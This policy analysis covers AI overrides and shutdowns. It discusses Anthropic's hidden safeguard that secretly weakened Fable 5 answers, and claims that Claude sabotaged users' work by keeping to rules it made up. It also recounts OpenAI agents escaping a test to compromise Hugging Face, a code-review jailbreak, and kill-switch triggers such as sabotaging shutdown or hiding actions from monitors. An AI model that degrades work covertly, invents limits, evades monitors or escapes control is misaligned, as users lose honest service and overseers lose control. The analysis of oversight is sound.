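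Doubts about Claude persisted after the safeguard ended. Later in 2026, Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian article drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, described entrepreneurs who accused Claude of sabotaging their work. One of them, Pietro Schirano, had built a tool to keep tasks away from Claude. Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He said that in long tasks the model sometimes keeps following rules it has made up, and he described the original Fable 5 safeguard as a mistake that Anthropic had quickly corrected.

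The evidence for sabotage is weak. Even an apology from the chatbot would prove little because, as company founder Drew Breunig pointed out, a model may accept blame for a decision that was justified. But Anthropic's denial is less persuasive than it would have been before June, because users now know that it once weakened answers without telling the recipients.

In the same dispute, Anthropic acknowledged that it had trained a later model, Fable 5.2, with limits on some abilities that could speed up AI development. Those limits are part of the model's baseline, not an override, so there is no separate event to report in a notice. The appropriate disclosure is a general one, which Playtech reports Anthropic made in the model's documentation.

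### When secrecy could be justified

A company can tell users that a safeguard was triggered while keeping secret how it works, such as which words trigger it. Anyone who also wants to hide that it was triggered has to show that telling users would help attackers enough to outweigh the harm to everyone else of not being told.

Severe danger alone doesn't justify secretly weakening an AI system's answers, and doing so is especially hard to justify on subjects where a wrong answer can hurt someone. If a classifier mistakes a chemistry student for a would-be poisoner and the system gives deliberately faulty instructions, the student could follow them in a real laboratory and be injured. An open refusal withholds the dangerous information from both the student and a real poisoner without misleading either.

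Secrecy is easier to defend for a short investigation of one account. If a company suspects a customer is testing ways around its safeguards, it can watch the account without alerting the customer. As long as the AI's answers stay the same, this is monitoring, not an override. Weakening the answers would require stronger evidence, a named person to approve it, and an end date. If the suspicion proves wrong, the company should tell the customer which answers it weakened so the customer can redo the work.

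Another option is to notify users the next day that a safeguard had weakened an answer. An attacker could then no longer reword a request and immediately see whether the safeguard had acted again, but could still send a hundred versions at once and wait for the notices. The delay would also leave a programmer relying on bad code for a day before she learned of the problem.

A company can also reduce false positives by finding out who its users are. Anthropic was already planning to give vetted biology researchers access to abilities of Mythos 5 that it had restricted in Fable 5. A similar programme for AI researchers could let a university laboratory through without making the check easier for anonymous users to evade. It would help independent researchers and small companies less, because they may find it harder to prove their credentials.

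### Telling an auditor instead

A company could instead tell an independent auditor about each hidden override, and the auditor could estimate the error rate. In the example with 2,900 flagged requests, the auditor could examine a random sample of 300. If 207 were harmless, the auditor could report that about 69% of all flagged requests were harmless, give or take five percentage points. The company could publish that result without revealing how the classifier worked.

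The auditor would need other methods to find the targets the check missed. The example has only 100 of them among almost 10 million unflagged requests, so a random sample would probably contain none. The auditor could instead write test requests that the safeguard should catch and count how many get through.

External evaluators already test versions of Anthropic's models and contribute to its decisions about whether to launch them. Auditors of hidden overrides would instead need access to real users' requests after launch. Those requests may contain trade secrets or personal data, and they may soon be deleted. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days. An auditor who visited every three months would find most of the data since the last visit gone unless the company had set samples aside.

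An auditor could also investigate whether the safeguard served safety or protected the company's market position. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a laboratory worried about AI improving itself should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it. *Behold Mythos!* objects to the restriction even if users are notified, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to build competing applications on Windows. An auditor could establish which organisations the safeguard affected, but whether Anthropic should restrict competitors is a separate question from whether it should tell them about the restriction.

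For the individual user, an auditor is a poor substitute for a notice. The programmer with the weakened code would still not know that she should check it, even if the auditor had marked her request as a false positive. The auditor could make the company contact her, but that would amount to a delayed notice. Researchers would face a similar problem. The company could exempt their accounts from the safeguard, but they would then be testing a different system from the one the public uses. If it didn't exempt them, they would need someone to tell them how many of their test runs the safeguard had affected.

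## Decisions about people that a human has changed

Many of the people most affected by an override never use the AI system. In the payroll vacancy described earlier, the ranking tool shortlisted candidate 4, and recruiter 12 removed her without giving a reason. She received only a standard rejection. Similarly, a judge, doctor or official can depart from a score that the defendant, patient or benefit claimant has never seen.

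Candidate 4 needs to know both what the tool recommended and that a recruiter overrode it, because either fact alone could mislead her. If the company tells her only that it uses a ranking tool, she will probably blame the tool, and may rewrite her CV to suit software that had already ranked her fourth out of 140. If it tells her only that a recruiter made the decision, she can't know that the recruiter overrode the tool to exclude her. With both facts, she can ask for the recruiter's reason and, if she suspects discrimination, compare herself with the people the recruiters added.

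The same applies when a hospital's software marks a patient's scan as urgent and a radiologist downgrades it. If another doctor finds a tumour months later, the patient needs to know about both the warning and the downgrade to tell whether the software missed the tumour or the radiologist overruled a correct warning. Even a favourable override can matter. A benefit claimant whose caseworker corrects a low score will want to know about the error if the same software will assess her again next year.

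### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. The duty applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and covers systems that only "assist in making decisions". An employer therefore can't avoid it by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. A sentence in the job advertisement would probably satisfy the duty, but it would not tell candidate 4 that the tool had shortlisted her.

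The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. Many patients do not have this right, because diagnostic software is usually classed as high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III, although the annex does include emergency triage.

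Article 86 may not cover candidate 4, because it applies only to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of the system, and the recruiter went against the output by rejecting her. On a narrow reading, she has no right to an explanation, while an applicant whom the tool ranked last does. Recital 171 of the Act supports this reading, since it describes the right as applying where a decision is based "mainly" on the output.

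On a broader reading, the output was one basis for the decision because the recruiter worked from the tool's shortlist. Article 86 also grants an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, and "it recommended you and we disagreed" describes such a role. Under the same recital, the explanation should help people exercise their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) similarly argues that it must enable them to challenge decisions effectively. Candidate 4 can't do that if she doesn't know who or what rejected her.

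The broader reading fits the purpose of the right better, but the word "mainly" makes it uncertain, and no court has settled the question. The answer may depend on the kind of override. If software recommends stopping a claimant's benefit and an official halves it instead, the recommendation has still shaped the decision, but if a recruiter rejects an applicant before opening the software's ranking, the ranking did not affect the decision.

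Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Digital Omnibus delayed the main rules for Annex III systems until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision, so they may want an override. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

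The EU Court of Justice has interpreted both articles broadly. Its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 concerned a woman who was refused a loan by a German lender after it received her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not have had the information to give her one.

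In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

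These judgments give candidate 4 little help, because a person really did decide to reject her. An explanation of the ranking formula also wouldn't tell her why the recruiter did so. It might show that another year of experience would have moved her from fourth to second, but the recruiter might have removed her anyway. Shortly before the AI Act was adopted, the commentary from AlgoSoc questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. The best answer is that Article 86 covers decisions in which a human played a real part, provided that courts don't read "on the basis of" too narrowly.

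Candidate 4's most useful right may be the ordinary right, under Article 15, to a copy of her personal data. Her rank is personal data, and the record of her removal probably is too. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on an exam candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. In *Pankki S* (2023), it held that a bank customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data, but generally not who they were. Candidate 4 could therefore probably obtain the entry showing that someone removed her at 11:05, without the recruiter's name, but only if she thought to ask and the company had logged the override.

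### Overrides in name only

Under the GDPR, an organisation should not be able to escape these rules by having an employee approve every result or make a trivial change to it. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

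The EDPS makes a similar point, though it says it is not offering a legal interpretation. It wants deployers to presume that a system is in effect deciding by itself if people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to organise human oversight accordingly. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool.

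A practical test is whether the outcome would have been different if the employee had accepted the tool's output. Moving an applicant from 90th to 89th place changes the record, but she is still rejected, so the decision is still based on the tool. The test is less useful when an employee seriously reviews a case and agrees with the tool. The log may look the same as if the employee had approved the output without reviewing it, unless it also shows what the employee examined.

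The table sets out how the rights probably apply in three situations:

| Right | Nobody reviews the output | A human approves it as a formality | A human genuinely departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is used (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no mention of the override is required |
| Information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
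| Explanation of the system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Only where other EU law does not provide it | Same | Uncertain |
| Copy of personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably including any record of the override |

A person is therefore least assured of getting an explanation when a human has genuinely changed the result. Lawmakers mostly treated human involvement as a protection against bad software, but people who override software can also treat others unfairly.

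### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Some of the most detailed evidence of such unfairness comes from bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decided whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. A risk tool described in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) added up points for the answers to twelve questions. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), no verified local address (2), earlier misdemeanours (2) and a history of drug use (2) scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would have made the defendant high-risk.

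From June 2011, state law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Court staff gave judges the risk level by phone. According to Albright (2025), judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Judges often overrode the recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%.

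*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), an earlier draft, examined whether the departures affected Black and white defendants equally. It used about 142,000 cases and compared defendants who became eligible for the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who did not. Any general change in judges' behavior should have affected both groups, so the difference between them estimates the recommendation's effect. The comparison controlled for the exact risk score, charge, judge and county, among other things.

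The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4, a statistically significant difference. Before June 2011, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had avoided money bail at similar rates. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if judges had always followed the tool. Albright calculated that this gap would have been 3.3 points, compared with the actual gap of 9.3.

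Most of this racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When the analysis allowed for differences in how judges responded to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The Intercept (2020) quoted a different explanation from Megan Stevenson, a researcher who has studied the Kentucky reform. Discussing a 2019 study, she said that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. The 2024 analysis suggests that differences between judges mattered more.

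Albright found this pattern by comparing recommendations with decisions across the state, together with data on race. A notice to each defendant would not have exposed it. If a judge had told every defendant that the state recommended no money bail and that she had departed from the recommendation because of flight risk, each could have disputed the reason, but none could have seen that judges elsewhere in the state were following the same recommendation much more often. The court data did not include what judges and staff had discussed on the phone.

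The racial estimate comes from a working paper, and the main text of the 2025 version no longer includes it. According to that version, the 2011 law required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change in bail decisions may therefore reflect judges hearing risk levels for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases, so this probably explains only a small part of the overall effect. The 2025 version does not repeat the comparison by race with a correction for this.

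### Immigration detention in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2012 to help decide whom to detain. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, obtained through a freedom of information request. Officers and supervisors who disagreed with the tool had to enter an explanation, so ICE had the kind of override record that the Kentucky data lacked.

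The record showed that officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated someone low-risk than when it rated someone high-risk, which suggests a preference for detention. Their rate of disagreement also rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the algorithm had not changed. The officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump, and Koulish and Calvo attribute much of the variation to politics. The timing fits that explanation, but the mix of cases also affected how often officers disagreed.

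ICE's experience shows the danger of automatically changing a system because people keep overriding it. Koulish and Calvo counted 19 versions of the algorithm in the period and argue that policymakers kept editing it to reduce disagreement. If officers were overriding sound recommendations because they preferred detention, those edits would have built the officers' bias into the tool.

The Intercept reported that release on bond had disappeared in 2015 from the recommendations ICE's system could make. In June 2017, ICE also removed outright release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. According to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, an officer who wanted to release someone then had to override the recommendation manually.

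*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and after the 2017 change. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode recommendations to detain, before or after it. Supervisors also became more likely after the change to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Hausman cites research in which criminal court judges overrode more than half of detention recommendations, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference.

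The 2017 change set a new baseline for everyone, so it was not an override. However, a detained person who learned that the officer had followed the software's recommendation might think the software had compared detention with release, when it could no longer recommend release. A useful explanation of an individual decision would therefore include the options the system could recommend, as well as the one it chose.

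Hausman could not test whether officers treated people differently by race or nationality, because the ICE data contained no demographic information. A company or agency that wants to detect such differences must be able to link overrides to this information. Because the information is sensitive, the organization can store it separately from the log and let only an auditor combine the two.

The Kentucky and ICE evidence is old. The 2025 papers use records from 2017 or earlier, and the tools were much simpler than today's AI models. In hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often made exceptions to the results of a job test ended up with workers who left sooner. That study examined the quality of the managers' choices, not unequal treatment. Today's recruiters or doctors may not depart from AI recommendations in the same way as Kentucky judges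 did, but an organisation with good records could check.

### Videos that TikTok staff promoted by hand

Overrides on social media can affect people without any visible decision about them. In January 2023, Baker-White reported in the Forbes article *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* that TikTok staff could manually push chosen videos into users' feeds. According to an internal document, boosted videos made up about 1–2% of daily views. Some employees had broken the rules by boosting their own accounts or those of people close to them. The boosted videos carried no label, so viewers and other creators could not tell them from videos the algorithm had picked.

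TikTok said that it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said these made up about 0.002% of videos in US feeds. The internal figure is a share of views, not videos, so the two do not necessarily conflict. If both figures covered the same market, the average promoted video would have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video.

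The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to TikTok since August 2023. Article 17 requires hosting services to send affected users a statement of reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include removing a video and making it less visible. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision.

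This is much closer to a per-event notice than anything in the AI Act. Suppose TikTok's software clears a video and a moderator then demotes it for breaking the rules on dangerous stunts. TikTok must tell the creator about the demotion, and the creator can complain. But Article 17 does not specifically require the statement to mention that the software had cleared the video, even though that might be the creator's best argument on appeal.

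Article 17 does not cover boosting, because a boost restricts nothing, so a creator whose video loses its place in the feed to a boosted one has no right to a notice. The Act's labelling rule for advertisements does not apply if nobody paid for the promotion. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommendation systems, including the most significant criteria for what users see. If manual boosting has a large enough effect, the platform should arguably mention it there, but that would be only a general disclosure. As a very large platform, TikTok must also assess the risks of its recommendation system and undergo an independent audit every year, so an auditor could examine who boosts videos and why.

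## Shutting down a whole AI service

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers because of an order from the US government. Users could see that the models were gone, and Anthropic announced the same day that the order was the reason. The grounds for the order remained largely undisclosed, because the government published neither the order nor the evidence behind it. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed giving officials a clearer power to order such shutdowns. Their proposals do more to inform governments than users, and mostly ignore shutdowns that a company initiates itself.

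### From a ban on foreign nationals to a stop for everyone

The directive covered Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The directive cited national security authorities and required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

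CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But to apply it only to foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the company could not verify this at scale. A billing address does not show nationality, since a French engineer living in Boston may have the same kind of account as her American colleague. Companies that build products on Claude would also have had to check their own users. The only sure way to comply immediately was therefore to cut off all users.

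Two decisions caused the halt. The government barred one group of people, and Anthropic cut off everyone else because it could not tell the two groups apart. An accurate record should list both decisions. The government's ban did not cover American customers, so one who lost access might reasonably ask Anthropic to find a way to check nationality before it receives another such order.

Anthropic told customers in a statement that it was disabling both models for everyone because of a government directive, and that its other models would keep working. It apologised and said it was working to restore access "as soon as possible", but gave no date. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces a similar announcement on X dated 13 June.

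Customers had almost no time to prepare. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, cites an Axios headline saying that Anthropic itself had only 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a British legal commentary, criticises the order for cutting the UK off from the technology "without any warning". A company with 90 minutes can't give its customers a week to find another supplier, but it could still message them before the cut-off so that a programmer could save her work.

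The stop could still be silent for a customer's own users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, so an airline whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 could have switched to that model within minutes, and its passengers would have had no reason to suspect the change.

### What the government did not explain

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

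Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department. Perez writes that the directive is unpublished, that nobody has stated its legal basis, and that officials disclosed no specific national security finding.

Most public information about the government's reasons therefore comes from the company it acted against. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing the danger as small. The government may have had evidence it did not share, and it had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak. But it could have named the law it was using, the general kind of risk and the conditions for lifting the order, none of which would have helped an attacker. Customers would then have had some idea whether to wait a few days or rebuild their products on another model.

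No existing AI law set a procedure for such a stop. A presidential order signed a week earlier recognised the risks of advanced AI, but Perez points out that it did not settle who may halt a model and expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new ones. The government used export controls instead, the first known use of that kind according to Greenberg Traurig. Small Wars Journal reports Rozenshtein's objection that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

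Access returned in stages. Perez cites a report of 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. During those 19 days, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak. This supports Anthropic's account of what worried the government, but not its claim that the worry was exaggerated.

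All users lost the model in June and knew it. They got it back in July, but the new classifier added an automated check that could override individual requests, perhaps including harmless ones from programmers who wanted help repairing their code. Whether users learned of an override depended on the notices Anthropic shows when a classifier intervenes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in the House, a bill that would give federal shutdown orders a basis in statute. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the bill as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Congress had not enacted it or any other federal regime for stopping AI by early October, when Perez completed his study.

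The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". But the text that Lieu posted has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident can hardly explain why the sponsors wrote the bill, though it may have affected when they introduced it.

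The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. It would cover a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial services would be exempt.

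The revenue test could exclude a newly released model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing from the public in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. If it means the company's large models in general, Anthropic's revenue from older models would count. The second reading makes more sense. The Secretary of Homeland Security could confirm it when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

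Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, each covered company must be able to stop its model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme, which could include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have no switch of their own and that the company would carry out any order.

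These milder measures are less disruptive than a shutdown, but users may find them as hard to detect as OpenAI's rerouting of ChatGPT messages.

**Trigger.** The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
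- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

All of these must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. This exclusion lets companies look for dangerous behavior without risking a shutdown order each time they find some, but it is unclear whether it would cover the incident that preceded the bill. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing. The government could reply that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The government's reading is more sensible, since outsiders need protection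 from an escaped test at least as much as from an ordinary product, but the bill should state it.

The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. According to Anthropic, the government was reacting to a way people might misuse Fable 5, and the model had not escaped anyone's control or caused serious damage. The Secretary would have had to argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Even then, merely demonstrating the jailbreak might count as testing.

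### After a government order

A company that receives an order must carry it out. It must also, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied.

Preserving a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds) and telemetry (data a system automatically collects about its own operation) could help investigators rerun the model and reconstruct what it did. But the bill does not define telemetry, so it is unclear whether the term includes users' requests, the system prompt or classifier settings. Without these, investigators might be unable to reproduce an answer even if they had the weights.

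The duty also cannot preserve data that the company has already deleted. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, if an incident began six weeks before an order, its earliest records might be gone. The bill does not specify how long the company must keep the remaining data.

The company must notify "each operator or user" of the order and how much it might affect them, but only "to the extent practicable". That qualification is reasonable for people the company cannot reach, such as the airline's passengers, but the bill doesn't require the airline to pass the notice on to them. The bill also doesn't define "operator", so a company might read "operator or user" as allowing it to notify only the airline.

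Anthropic's announcement in June would probably have met this standard, since it disclosed both the order and its effect. The bill would therefore require roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily. It would not entitle users to be told why the order was given, how long the stop was likely to last, or what they could use instead.

After the company confirms that it has carried out the order, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is a strength, because officials do not have to rely on the company's own account. However, the Secretary has to verify compliance with the order, and the duty to notify users comes from the bill itself, so an auditor could establish that a model had stopped running everywhere without checking whether anyone had told its users.

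The Secretary must report the incident to Congress. The report must include the determination that led to the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. Such a report would have given legislators, at least, much of the information that was missing in June. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it.

**Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, even if the order harms them more than it harms the company. It also sets no end date for an order and no procedure for restarting the model. If the bill had applied to Fable 5, Anthropic could have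 exhausted its appeal to the Secretary in about a week and still had no timetable for restoring the model.

The penalty for a violation is up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if the company breaches the emergency provisions. Those provisions include the duty to notify users, so the higher penalty could apply to a company that stops its model without telling them. This seems unlikely in practice, because the Secretary has to consider good faith and the seriousness of the violation, and a minor breach does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might argue that a late notice was a minor breach. Fable 5 was back in less than 30 days, so under that argument users could have been notified after the stop was over.

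**Public records.** Nonpublic information that a company submits under the bill is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state and local laws. This would protect trade secrets and details that attackers could use, and companies may report more candidly if competitors cannot read their submissions. But the exemption also covers harmless nonpublic information. A journalist could not use these laws to obtain a company's confirmation that it had stopped a model, even years later. Koulish and Calvo's study of immigration detention depended on a request of this kind. The exemption applies only to what companies submit, so the Secretary's own order might still be open to such a request unless another exemption protected it.

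### Stops that no government ordered

The bill requires companies to be able to slow, restrict and shut down their models, but they have to notify users only "upon an order", not when they act on their own initiative.

Suppose a company finds that its model has been hiding actions from a monitoring system, and moves all its customers to an earlier version the same day. Under the kill switch bill, it must report the incident to the Secretary but can leave the model's name in the menu unchanged, though consumer law might require a correction. If the Secretary ordered the same change, the bill would require the company to notify its users. The change affects users the same way in both cases, and they need the information just as much.

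This gap matters because companies are likely to stop their own systems far more often than governments order them to. They notice problems earlier and don't need to establish that a covered incident has occurred. Officials could also use the gap. If an agency informally asks a company to restrict a model and the company agrees, there is no order, and so no notice to users, no audit and no report to Congress. Perez describes a comparable case in June, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. That model was not yet in use, but the same kind of pressure could work on a running service.

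The simplest amendment would require a company to tell users whenever it used one of the listed measures against a covered model, no matter who made the decision. Suspensions of individual accounts might need an exception while the company investigates a suspected attacker, but a switch that affects every customer would rarely need one.

### California's proposals

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". Two years later he asked a group of experts how to make sure companies and the state could shut down dangerous models. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), from September, refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures.

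*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, announced the resulting recommendations. The state would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

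Some features of California's proposal go further than the federal bill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, describes a power to act before an incident occurs, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect immediately. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

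On the question of who must learn of a stop, California's plans are stronger for the state than for users. The governor's list of recommendations includes reports to government but no notice to the people who use a model. The investigation could give the public an account of what happened, if the office publishes its findings, but it would come after the event. The table compares the arrangements:

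| Kind of stop | What the government learns | What users learn | What legislators or the public learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | It issued the directive itself | Anthropic announced the stop and its cause the same day | Nothing official beyond a confirmation that the directive existed |
| Company's own stop under the AI Kill Switch Act | A report, if there was a covered incident | No duty to tell them | No duty to tell them |
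| Government order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Confirmation as soon as practicable, then an audit | The order and its likely effect, as soon as and as far as practicable | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
| State order under California's proposals | Incident reports, then an investigation after each order | No notice in the governor's list | Updated safety guidance |

California's recommendations are not binding. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. A similar idea has returned in Congress, where three representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The act would create an emergency power to stop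 models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline was not yet law, and when to use the power was still a matter of judgment.

Any of these proposals could include a two-stage notice. When access ends, the company would tell users what has stopped, who ordered it and what still works. The first notice needs no secret information, and the company can write most of it in advance. A second notice could give the reasons and the conditions for a restart once officials have decided what they can safely publish. An emergency may justify delaying the explanation, but only until the danger has passed.

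### Who decides, and on what evidence

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches without specifying who may use them, what they would shut off and when a shutdown is justified. The objection only partly applies to the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill lists the available measures and names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the official who may use them. The Secretary would have to act through the federal cybersecurity agency and consult two other officials.

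The bill is much less precise about when a stop is justified. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is a definite threshold, although the full cost of an incident may not be clear for months. A "loss-of-control scenario" can be interpreted far more broadly. One of the bill's examples is a system that behaves contrary to its instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. A determined official could probably apply this to a company's AI agent that deletes a client's accounts after someone told it to leave them alone. The bill requires a proportionate response, which limits what the Secretary may order but not how readily the Secretary may find that an incident has occurred.

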